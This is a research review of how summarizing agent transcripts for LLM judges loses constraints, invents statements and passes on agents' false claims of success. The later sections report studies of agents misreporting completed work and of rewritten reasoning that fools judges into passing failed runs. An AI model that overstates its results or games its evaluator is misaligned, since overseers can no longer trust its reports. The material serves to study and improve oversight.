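*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes constraints that compaction deletes from constraints that remain in a long context but lose their influence on the model. The same distinction applies to judges. A stronger judge may notice a rule that a weaker one overlooked in a long transcript, which raises c, but it cannot notice a rule that the summarizer removed.

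### Omission rates in summaries of dialogues

Clinical consultations provide unusually good data on omissions because doctors can compare a summary with the transcript. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 model-written notes on primary care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. The doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions. They classed 286 of these as major, meaning that the loss could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

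The rate sounds low because the denominator includes every sentence, and doctors counted an omission only when the missing sentence was clinically relevant. Each note had an average of 3.8 omissions, about 0.6 of them major. One version of the prompt produced 24 major omissions in 25 notes, while a revised version that asked for important negative findings, drug allergies and exact quantities produced 10. In another experiment, the model extracted facts from the transcript first and wrote the note from those. Major omissions rose to 47, because the extraction step was an additional summary that could leave out facts.

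Other studies examined AI scribes, which are products that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on acted-out visits and found 127 errors in 44 notes. Of these errors, 88 were omissions, an average of two per note. One note on an ear examination did not say which ear. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 356 drafts from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and rated them as potentially serious in 2%. In one of the worst cases, the draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

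The physicians usually reviewed a draft several hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions themselves. Biro and colleagues point out that noticing an omission requires recalling what is missing, whereas a reader can recognize an added or incorrect statement on the page.

Newer products still leave things out. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected 565 notes from three scribes in June and August 2026 and confirmed at least one omission in 15.4% of them. They also found that such rates depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. Two model reviewers tried to refute each suspected error. On a sample of these errors, changing only the reviewers' instruction from strict to lenient raised the share that survived from 9.3% to 79.0%.

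None of these figures can substitute for p, because they measure the loss of clinically relevant facts, while p concerns the fact that makes a run faulty. Asgari and colleagues' 3.45% is a share of sentences and Taylor and colleagues' 18% is a share of notes, so the two figures do not conflict.

A summary can also leave out information that was lost before it reached the summarizer. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated visits in which an interpreter made mistakes. Of nine interpreter omissions, six carried through to one AI scribe's notes and seven to another's. An agent pipeline has the same weakness if its logging software cuts off long tool outputs before the summarizer reads them.

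### Whether models notice missing text

A team could try to catch omissions by having another model compare the summary with the transcript. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a much easier version of this task. It removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the edited version and asked what was missing. The score was F1, which combines the share of missing items that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model averaged 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on the code changes.

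Models detected added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. The researchers suspect that missing lines are harder to detect because the attention mechanism, which relates parts of the input to one another, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation. The models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better at comparing two nearly identical texts.

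Summaries are harder to check, since they reword everything and leave out most of the original on purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes, using pairs in which one note was clean and the other had a single error. The judge read the full transcript along with the note. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper calls this win rate "paired discrimination", but it differs from the difference in flag rates defined above, for which guessing gives zero.)

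On single notes, the judge version with the best win rate flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. Asking explicitly about completeness, scoring instead of answering yes or no, and averaging eight answers made little difference. These judges ran without reasoning. A model from another family, which could run only with reasoning, flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones. Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of either.

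Turning the search for gaps into a series of specific questions helped. A pipeline first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each appeared in the note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure and allowed it to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. The team works at a company that sells evaluation tools, but it has released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgments.

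Extracting facts helped here but did harm in Asgari and colleagues' experiment because the two studies used the facts differently. Fox and colleagues used them as a checklist and kept the transcript as the standard, while Asgari and colleagues had the model write the note from the facts alone.

A judge that reads only a summary has even less chance of noticing a gap than these models, which all had the original text. A marker such as "tool output not included" would appear in the summaries of both faulty and clean runs, so it would not help the judge tell them apart, but it would at least show that the summary does not settle which kind of run it was. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) makes the similar point that coding agents continuing from a compacted history have little reason to look for missing information unless they know it is missing.

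### Scoring a summary for completeness

The most direct way to score completeness is to have a model grade the summary. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CompactionRL* for coding agents that summarize their own history and then continue. They compared an agent whose reinforcement learning included writing summaries with one whose training did not. Claude Opus 5 read each run and scored the summaries from 0 to 5, where 3 means usable with clear defects and 4 means high quality. The analysis covered 79 samples.

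| What the summary should preserve or support | Trained without summaries | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| History of failures | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Useful continuation | 3.05 | 3.15 |

Even after training, the scores for current state and failure history stayed below 4, although the prompt included an instruction to report errors and how the agent had dealt with them. The failure history score improved by only 0.10, the least of the four kinds of content. The paper gives a confidence interval only for the overall gain of 0.22, which runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so the differences between the four kinds may be noise. If the grader overlooks omissions as the clinical judges did, the scores are too high.

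In one run, the agent trained without summaries recorded an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. It kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. A judge could make the same mistake and fail a run that had recovered. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the coding agent's summaries, the agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of 200 tasks, depending on the summarizer.

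Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, measure completeness without asking a model whether a summary is good. They divide the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them. A second model, the reconstructor, reads the summary and the visible blocks and tries to write out the hidden ones. A third model compares each reconstruction with the original. For hidden block i, recall rᵢ is the share of the original content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision pᵢ is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. With m hidden blocks, the score of a summary S is

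Q(S) = (1/m) · Σ (rᵢ + pᵢ)

A long summary could score well by copying the history, so the training reward subtracts a penalty for length:

R(S) = Q(S) − λ·|S| / L_max

Here |S| is the length of the summary, L_max is the maximum length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Of the four values of λ tested, 0.1 worked best.

If the block with step 41 is hidden and the summary omits the error, the reconstructor will probably write that the refund succeeded. That lowers recall, because the error is missing, and precision, because the success is invented. Leaving out routine steps lowers these scores less, since the reconstructor can often fill them in correctly.

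Zhang and colleagues used this reconstruction reward to train a small summarizer and compared it with one trained on a model's direct grades of its summaries. An agent using the reconstruction-trained summarizer scored 0.48 on a web-search benchmark and solved 59% of coding tasks, compared with 0.41 and 54% using the one trained on direct grades, and 0.52 and 63% using the full history. On a test of memory for long conversations, training on direct grades lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.36, while training on reconstruction raised it to 0.47. The score with the full history was 0.77, so even the best of these summaries lost a great deal of information.

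For a judging pipeline, Q(S) has two weaknesses. The reconstructor receives half the original history, so it may recover the refund error from the agent's remark at step 42 even if the summary never mentions it. The score also gives no extra weight to the content that decides the verdict. A 20-token error message is about 4% of a block, and a summary that omits it can still score well if it preserves the rest. A version for judging could remove every trace of the decisive tool results from the history the reconstructor receives and have it predict only whether each call succeeded.

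## Statements in the summary that the transcript does not support

Like an omission, an unsupported statement can hide a fault, but it can also make an acceptable run look faulty. Even a low rate of invented faults matters, because most runs are usually acceptable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty and the summarizer omits the fault in 30% of them, which hides 15 faults. If it also invents a fault in 2% of the other 950 runs, it makes 19 acceptable runs look faulty.

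### Where unsupported statements come from

The table gives an example of each kind, using variants of the refund run. The refund fails in some variants, and in others it goes through and the correct verdict is a pass.

| Kind | What the transcript shows | Sentence in the summary | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event | The refund call fails and the agent never retries it. | "The agent retried the call, which succeeded." | False pass |
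| Plan reported as done | The agent writes that it will check eligibility, then issues the refund without checking. | "The agent checked eligibility and issued the refund." | False pass |
| Wrong speaker | The refund goes through. The customer guesses that the money will arrive by Friday. | "The agent promised the money by Friday." | False rejection |
| Wrong order | The first refund call fails and a retry succeeds. | "The agent called the refund tool twice, and the last call failed." | False rejection |
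| Dropped hedge | The refund call fails. The agent writes that the refund may have gone through anyway. | "The refund went through." | False pass |
| Merging error | An early chunk mentions a past refund on another order. The new refund fails in a later chunk. | "The customer received the refund." | False pass |

Most of these kinds of unsupported statements can push the verdict either way. An invented customer complaint could lead the judge to fail a good run, and a summary that reverses the order of events could hide that the agent issued a refund before checking eligibility. Reporting plans as completed actions nearly always favors the agent, because agents usually plan to do the task properly.

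Invented events tend to be plausible. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* found that GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca-13B often added inferences that fit the conversation but were not fully supported by it, which older summarization models did not do. In a customer-service run, the most plausible way to fill a gap is to say that the refund succeeded, so such inferences probably produce more false passes than false rejections. Small summarizers are a particular risk. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) found that the faithfulness score of summaries by Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.72 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.95 with 7 billion.

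A summarizer can mistake a plan for an action, but the agent's own text may already contain the mistake. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and later reports with the record of what they did. The reports drifted toward the plan, and more so when the agent had departed further from it. A summarizer that relies on the agent's text would therefore encounter the wrong account in both the plan and the report. VAGEN's rule of leaving plans out of the summary would not correct the report.

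### Lost hedges and conditions

Dropping a qualifier can change a statement's meaning while keeping its topic. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. After compaction, the summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it. A judge given that summary would probably fail a run in which the agent had correctly left the second file alone.

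Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied conditions that must be met before an agent may act. In their simulated office tasks, one model call reviewed a request and found an unmet condition, another wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action from the note. In one case, the first call found that a document lacked the security approval needed to share it. The second described the approval in its note as a formality that could wait until after the deadline, and the third tried to send the document. Light summarization weakened the condition or dropped it entirely in 25% of cases, and a procedure that simulated several handoffs did so in 97.2%. The two procedures framed the task differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of repeated summarizing alone.

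Restoring an explicit label that the action was blocked reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the description of the missing approval left them at 73.4%. The model choosing the action had instructions not to let mere caveats stop it, so the difference might be smaller for a judge. Still, if a shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds and the agent pays one without it, "manager approval was pending" is a poor summary. "The agent needed approval before paying and did not have it" is better because it states both the requirement and the violation.

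Hedges about facts can disappear in the same way. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence laundering" for when one component passes an uncertain decision to the next without the uncertainty, making the decision look more reliable than it is. The component can produce the same text whether it was nearly undecided between two interpretations or confident in one. If a tool returns an ambiguous status code and the summarizer guesses that it means "refunded", the judge receives the guess with no sign of doubt.

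### How merging keeps errors alive

Merging can create errors by joining details from different parts of a run, as in the last row of the table. It can also preserve errors from earlier summaries, since the merging model usually has no source to check them against. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how often errors persist when each note builds on the previous one. A chain of eight agents played a small game with hidden rules, one attempt each. After playing, each agent wrote a new note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake 60% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 49% with GPT-6 Astra. It corrected the mistake only 16% and 20% of the time, respectively, and otherwise left the rule out.

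Wrong statements were rare in these notes, at 6% and 4% of the facts in the later ones. But each writer had just played the game and could compare the note with what had happened. A model that merges two chunk summaries cannot make that comparison, so it would probably correct fewer mistakes. Telling writers to revise the note carefully or to record what they had verified made little difference to how well the next agents played, while letting them read the full record of earlier attempts helped a lot.

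*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* reports similar evidence. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two methods that replaced the intermediate summaries with original passages raised one faithfulness score by about 10 points on books. Adding passages while keeping the summaries left such scores close to those from merging the summaries alone. The measure compares the final text with the source, so it favors text built from copied passages. The researchers also found that the intermediate summaries helped with coverage, so replacing them could reduce unsupported statements but increase omissions.

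### DIAL-SUMMER: errors in summaries of conversations

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) count these errors in detail for ordinary dialogue. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Two trained annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. Five kinds concern speakers and turns, and the other five concern the content of a turn.

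The researchers then gave four model judges the conversation and its summary and asked about one kind of error at a time. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on summaries with the error and its accuracy on summaries without it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Error | What it means | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Turns appear in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% |
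| Missed turn | A whole turn is missing | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Speaker misattribution | Words or actions go to the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Speaker identity bias | The summary assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar | Not tested | Not tested |
| Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said appears as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong linking | Real details are joined incorrectly | 68.8% | 54.1% |
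| Changed meaning | A word or phrase alters what the speaker meant | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Extrinsic conversation | A speaker is credited with something nobody said | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Extrinsic context | The summarizer adds its own explanation or correction | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Missed conversation | Any detail at all is missing | Not tested | Not tested |

At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries, not counting viewpoint distortion or the two kinds of missing content. Errors in the content of a turn affected 62% of summaries, and 24% had turns in the wrong order or words credited to the wrong speaker. Most kinds of hallucination occurred in about 15% to 30% of summaries, but identity bias never occurred, probably because the speakers were labeled only "Human" and "Assistant". Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8% of summaries, and 29.7% left out a turn.

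The 70.3% reflects a strict standard that fails a summary for one altered phrase, whereas Anthropic's raters could accept a summary with minor deficiencies. Many of these errors would not affect a verdict. But the conversations were very short compared with a 60-step agent run, and had no separate tool log for the summarizer to misread.

Summaries commonly place a requirement earlier than the person stated it, which could easily cause a false rejection. In an example from the data, a person asked for fun morning shows, received three suggestions, and only then explained that they meant talk shows. The summary put that requirement in the original request, so the assistant seemed to have ignored it. If the customer in the refund run asked at step 50 for the money to go to a different card, a summary that moved this request to the beginning would make the agent's earlier choice of card look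 like a mistake.

Viewpoint distortion is especially relevant to agents because it includes reporting an action as done when the speaker only claimed to have done it. In the refund run, the agent told the customer that the refund had gone through, so the summary "the agent refunded the customer" would present a claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues consider this error acceptable in casual settings but a problem in conversations such as those between a bank and its client. GPT-5 detected it fairly well, while the other three judges scored between 52% and 57%.

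Content the summarizer added tended to appear at the end of the summary, often as a comment on what a speaker was trying to do. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) likewise found that hallucinations increase toward the end of long summaries of documents. Summaries of agent runs usually end with the outcome, so the sentence that matters most to the judge may also be among the most likely to contain a hallucination.

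The judges' balanced accuracy at detecting hallucinations of any kind, using the paper's definitions, was between 61% and 68%. The best judge flagged summaries with a hallucination about 37 percentage points more often than those without. Changed meaning was the hardest kind to detect, with all four judges scoring between 48% and 55%. The researchers suspect that the judges tolerated more rewording than the annotators did, so part of this gap may reflect a disagreement about standards. Newer judges would probably score higher, but the judges tested here had the full conversation, which a pipeline's judge lacks.

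### Checking whether an entry has a source

Min and Chen (2026) ran a similar check on agents' summaries in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent system whose compaction prompt requires sections for decisions, unfinished work, constraints, pending user requests and exact identifiers. GPT-5.6 Luna worked on 90 tasks, three times each, in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. During these runs it wrote 667 summaries with a total of 26,881 entries.

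To check an entry, a program searched the tool outputs by keyword for related passages. Jev, the decision model, then received the passages, the previous summary and the new entries. For each entry, it estimated the probability that some of the information came from a tool output or the previous summary, rather than being only a plan, a decision or an interpretation of the task. Min and Chen counted an entry as unsupported if the probability was below 0.5.

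By this measure, 17.9% of all entries were unsupported. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 11.1% for constraints, 21.0% for decisions, 67.7% for unfinished work and 86.1% for pending user requests. These are upper bounds, because Jev often failed to recognize a source. The task instruction also did not count as a source, since the agent could still read it after compaction. An accurate restatement of the user's request could count as unsupported, which probably explains much of the figure for pending requests. A check for a judging pipeline would have to count the user's messages as evidence of what the user wanted.

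The check for unsupported statements should also reject earlier summaries as evidence. In Min and Chen's check, a fabricated statement that remained in one summary could count as a source for the next. The unsupported share fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in third and later ones, and they attribute the decline to earlier summaries becoming sources. Accepting earlier summaries suits an agent whose earlier history is gone, but a judging pipeline can keep the original transcript and check every entry against it.

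In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs, three contradicted them and four were supported. The most common problem, found in 15 runs, was that the summary changed the user's request. One user wanted to send a friend the movie titles she had asked for, but the summary recorded a plan to send "the movie list", and the agent sent every title in it. In a refund task, the summary added an instruction to report the resulting transaction, although the user had asked only for the refund. A judge that relied on these summaries might pass the agent that sent every title and fail an agent that issued the refund without reporting the transaction.

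Chen and colleagues, by contrast, attribute about 90% of compaction failures to omissions. They studied other models and tasks, and Min and Chen traced failures by checking whether the agent had followed an entry, which finds bad entries more reliably than missing ones. OpenClaw's prompt also encourages unsupported reasoning because it has fields for decisions and next steps. Of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected, 21 include at least one of the two. A summarizer writing for a judge doesn't need to plan the agent's next step, so removing those fields should eliminate many unsupported entries without making the verdict worse.

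### Support and correctness

Min and Chen also tested whether judges could recognize correct entries as well as supported ones. They sampled 300 entries about decisions and unfinished work, and model annotators labeled each for support and correctness. An entry was correct if following it would not violate any of the task's checks. Two rounds of annotation agreed on 98.7% of the support labels and 98.0% of the correctness labels, and the researchers resolved the disagreements.

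The judges were compared by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive entry above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. Jev's AUROC was 0.905 for support and 0.733 for correctness, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.792 and 0.639. Both judges were better at recognizing support, but only 24 entries were incorrect, so the correctness results are imprecise and the confidence intervals for the two properties overlap.

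Of the entries that Jev scored as supported, 96.9% were supported, but it found only 64.2% of all supported entries, so deleting the rest would discard about 36% of the entries that had a source. Removing low-scoring entries still helped the agents, raising the share of AppWorld test tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts from 64.3% to 73.2%. An agent can call a tool again if it needs a missing detail, but a judge with only the summary cannot, so marking doubtful entries would be safer for a judge than deleting them.

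Supported entries were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). Most of these entries were choices and plans, which can be sensible without any source, so support and correctness may be more closely related for reports of events. Even then, a supported entry can be wrong because it draws the wrong conclusion from a real observation or repeats a false statement from the transcript.

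In the refund run, the agent's last message falsely says that the refund went through, an example of what *MCAIR* (2026) calls completion unfaithfulness. A checker that accepts any part of the transcript as a source would treat that message as support for the same claim in a summary, even though the tool log contradicts it. Ramnath and colleagues told their annotators to check only whether a summary was faithful to the conversation, even if the conversation contained factual errors. A summary that accurately reports what the agent said can pass that check, but it gives the judge no reason to doubt the agent's claim unless it also includes the tool's error.

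Tool outputs can be wrong too. If the refund tool reported success but the bank later rejected the payment, a summary could match the whole transcript and still be wrong about whether the customer received the refund. A judge reading the full transcript would make the same mistake, so a better summarizer would not help. Only evidence from outside the run, such as the bank's records, could reveal the failure.

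A statement in the summary can also be true but unsupported. A summarizer whose input lacked the result of a refund call might still state that the call succeeded, and in most runs that would be true. The statement would not be evidence of success, because the summarizer would have written the same sentence if the call had failed. A source check for a judge therefore needs to match each statement to the right kind of evidence. The agent's messages can establish what the agent said, but the result of a refund call has to come from the tool log.

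## Summaries that repeat the agent's own claims of success

In a false success, the transcript already contains the agent's misleading claim. The summarizer can mislead the judge without inventing anything, by repeating that claim without attributing it to the agent.

### How a claim becomes a finding

The refund agent's last message is one short, confident sentence about exactly what the judge needs to know. It already reads like a summary, so the summarizer only has to shorten it. The evidence against it is harder to summarize. At step 41, the refund tool might have returned several hundred characters of order numbers, payment references and timestamps, with an error code somewhere among them. The summarizer has to find the code, work out what it means and check that no later call succeeded before it can report the result.

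The summary may then state that the agent refunded the customer. A reader of the transcript could see that this was the agent's own claim, but a judge reading the summary gets it as a third-person report from a model that took no part in the run, without the error that would contradict it. This can do more harm than leaving out the outcome. A careful judge might notice that the result was missing if the summary stated only that the agent called the refund tool, but is less likely to notice when the summary repeats the agent's claim.

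Researchers have mostly measured the parts of this process separately. Ramnath and colleagues found that about a fifth of their dialogue summaries presented a speaker's statement as fact. Most other evidence concerns how often agents make false claims and how judges respond to them. Those judges read the runs themselves rather than summaries, so applying the results to summarizers is an inference. A summarizer is also a language model reading the agent's text, so the same claims may mislead it, but it has a different task and might handle them better or worse.

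### How often agents falsely report success

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs by agents using models from eight families. The runs came from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A run was a false success if the message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and an honest failure if it contained phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer. Runs with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this sorting on 91.5% of 200 runs.

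| Type of service | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The sorting compares the message with the outcome of the whole task. If an agent canceled the right order but sent the refund to the wrong card, a truthful message about the cancellation would still count as a false success. The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated customer can check the state of the system there, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three services works that way.

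False successes can inflate a benchmark score. The true success rate over all these runs was 82.5%, but a judge that accepted the 616 false claims and was right about every other run would report 88.7%. The error would also differ between agents, because false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If two agents with those shares each failed 20% of their tasks, the same judge would report success rates of about 83% and 96%.

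Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but this did not prevent it from falsely claiming success. When it did so, it typically reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani's other figure, 75.8%, is the share of 1,879 failed AppWorld runs that the agent recorded as successes. Agents in AppWorld record their own status through a tool call. The runs came from two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, and Advani left out runs with no recorded status. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. False successes made up 88.2% of failures at the lowest difficulty level and 70.1% at the highest.

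False claims are also common in real programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that agents wrote for developers. They first collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The records were clear enough to show what was wrong with 339 of these, which they sorted into eleven subtypes in four categories, with some claims belonging to more than one.

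| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the code to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when the directory held ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio, although no test had isolated it. |
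| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. |

Overstated success has three subtypes. In the most common, with 110 claims, the agent reported incomplete work as complete. In another 71 claims, it promised behavior under conditions that its code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

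These shares describe only the errors that users noticed. To estimate how common false or unsupported claims are in general, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate sample of 435 reports and found that 162 (37.2%) contained at least one. This figure is not comparable with Advani's because it includes reports on successful work and counts errors that would not change a verdict.

The examples in the table are hard for a summarizer because most of the evidence in them is real. The 225 tests passed and the push succeeded, so a summary could report both accurately and still falsely conclude that the agent had finished. To expose the error, it would also have to record which repository the task required and which one received the code.

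### How judges respond to the claim

Advani gave five judges a sample of roughly 100 false successes, 100 true successes and 100 honest failures. Each judge returned a verdict and a confidence, which Advani combined into a score for how likely the run was to be a false success. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a lower figure means the judge tended to give true successes the higher score. The table shows the results when the judges read the whole run, the run without the agent's last message, and the run without any of the agent's messages, which left the user's requests, the tool calls and their results.

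| Judge | Whole run | Last message removed | All agent text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.545 |

No judge exceeded 0.65 in any condition, even when the prompt included a checklist or instructions to go through the run turn by turn. Removing the last message helped four of the five judges and removing all agent text helped three, but the gains were small. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.04 at this group size.

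Removing the agent's confident messages helped less than it should have if they were the judges' only problem, which suggests the judges also failed to recognize from the tool results that the final state was wrong. Advani argues that the judges had enough information and did not use it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the full task specification and 0.640 without the last message. But the judge with the specification also read the last message, so it is fairer to compare its score with the 0.576 it got on the whole run without the specification, and that comparison shows that the specification helped. Advani's format for storing runs also cuts tool results to 300 characters. If the judges read that version, some of the decisive evidence may have been missing, and the scores would apply to judging a mechanically shortened record.

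The comparison between false successes and honest failures gives clearer evidence that the agent's claims affect judges' scores. Both groups of runs failed, so a judge that ignored the claims should score them about equally, for an AUROC near 0.5. The judges' AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning they rated the honest failure as the worse run 70% to 82% of the time. If scores like these served as a reward in training, an agent that had failed a task would get a higher reward by hiding the failure.

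The AppWorld result is weaker evidence. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54, but that test also compared false successes with honest failures, so a perfect judge of completion would have scored only 0.5. The judges also saw only the sequence of calls, not the results.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better than the judges on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier learns the vocabulary of one kind of service, and moving it from airline to retail tasks, or the other way round, lowered its AUROC to about 0.7 or less. With 50 to 100 labeled examples per class from the new service, one version recovered to around 0.8. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from how the labels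 are defined, since a false success must contain a completion phrase and a true success need not.

Advani isolated the effect of the agent's claims by having a model rewrite the last messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, while leaving the agent's actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applied this method to nine judges and 800 web-agent runs. A model rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. In one example, an agent clicked March 31 instead of March 30 as the check-in date. The rewritten reasoning described the correct date as selected and confirmed, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

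Inventing progress had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is relative to the original rate. Rewriting only the style, to make the agent sound more competent, typically added 5 to 10 points. Stronger visual reasoners, such as o4-mini, were harder to mislead. The rewritten reasoning was more persistently false than most agents' reasoning would be, so these increases are closer to a worst case than to ordinary runs.

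A smaller experiment in the same paper ran two versions of a live web agent on 50 tasks. The versions differed only in whether their instructions asked for plain descriptions or for confident language that played down problems. They succeeded about equally often, but the two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points.

Judges also accept false reasoning that nobody has tampered with. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The researchers then read through a GPT-4o judge's mistakes. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the run. In another, the agent opened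 the wrong product but described it as the one in the requested row and column, and a judge without the screenshot accepted the description. The paper does not report how often each kind of mistake occurred.

### The closest tests of a summarizer

Two of these studies include judges that read model-written text in place of part of the record. In *Gaming the Judge*, a model wrote a caption for each screenshot, and GPT-4o judged the runs from the captions and the agent's reasoning. When the reasoning claimed invented progress, GPT-4o's false-pass rate rose by 17.5 points, from about 23% to 41%. The claims still misled the judge when the evidence against them was in text, but this setup did not test whether a summarizer would repeat them, because the judge read the agent's reasoning in full.

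Lù and colleagues tested NNetNav, an existing judge in which one model describes how the page changed after each action and another judges the run from those descriptions. Its precision was 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for a simpler judge that used the same model, Llama 3.3, and read the final page directly. The simpler judge passed slightly fewer of the successful runs (79.0% versus 82.4%). The difference in precision is evidence against using the summaries, but the two judges also had different prompts and scoring rules. The summaries described web pages rather than the agent's claims, so we can't tell from this result whether repeated claims caused the extra false passes.

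Summarizing might remove some of the agent's influence on the judge, because a summarizer that writes in a neutral tone would strip out the agent's confident style. But it would not remove a false statement that the refund went through, and *Gaming the Judge* found that such statements had a larger effect than style.

Yang and colleagues propose keeping the record of the work fixed and giving an evaluator three versions of the agent's report, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The task score should be the same each time. The experiment could also test a summarize-then-judge pipeline if a summarizer processed each version before the judge read it. Differences between the summaries would show how much of the agent's claim the summarizer passed on, and differences between the verdicts would show how much the claim affected the judge.

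### Removing the agent's text

The simplest remedy is to give the summarizer only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The summary then can't repeat the agent's claims of success, although it could still include a guess that the task succeeded.

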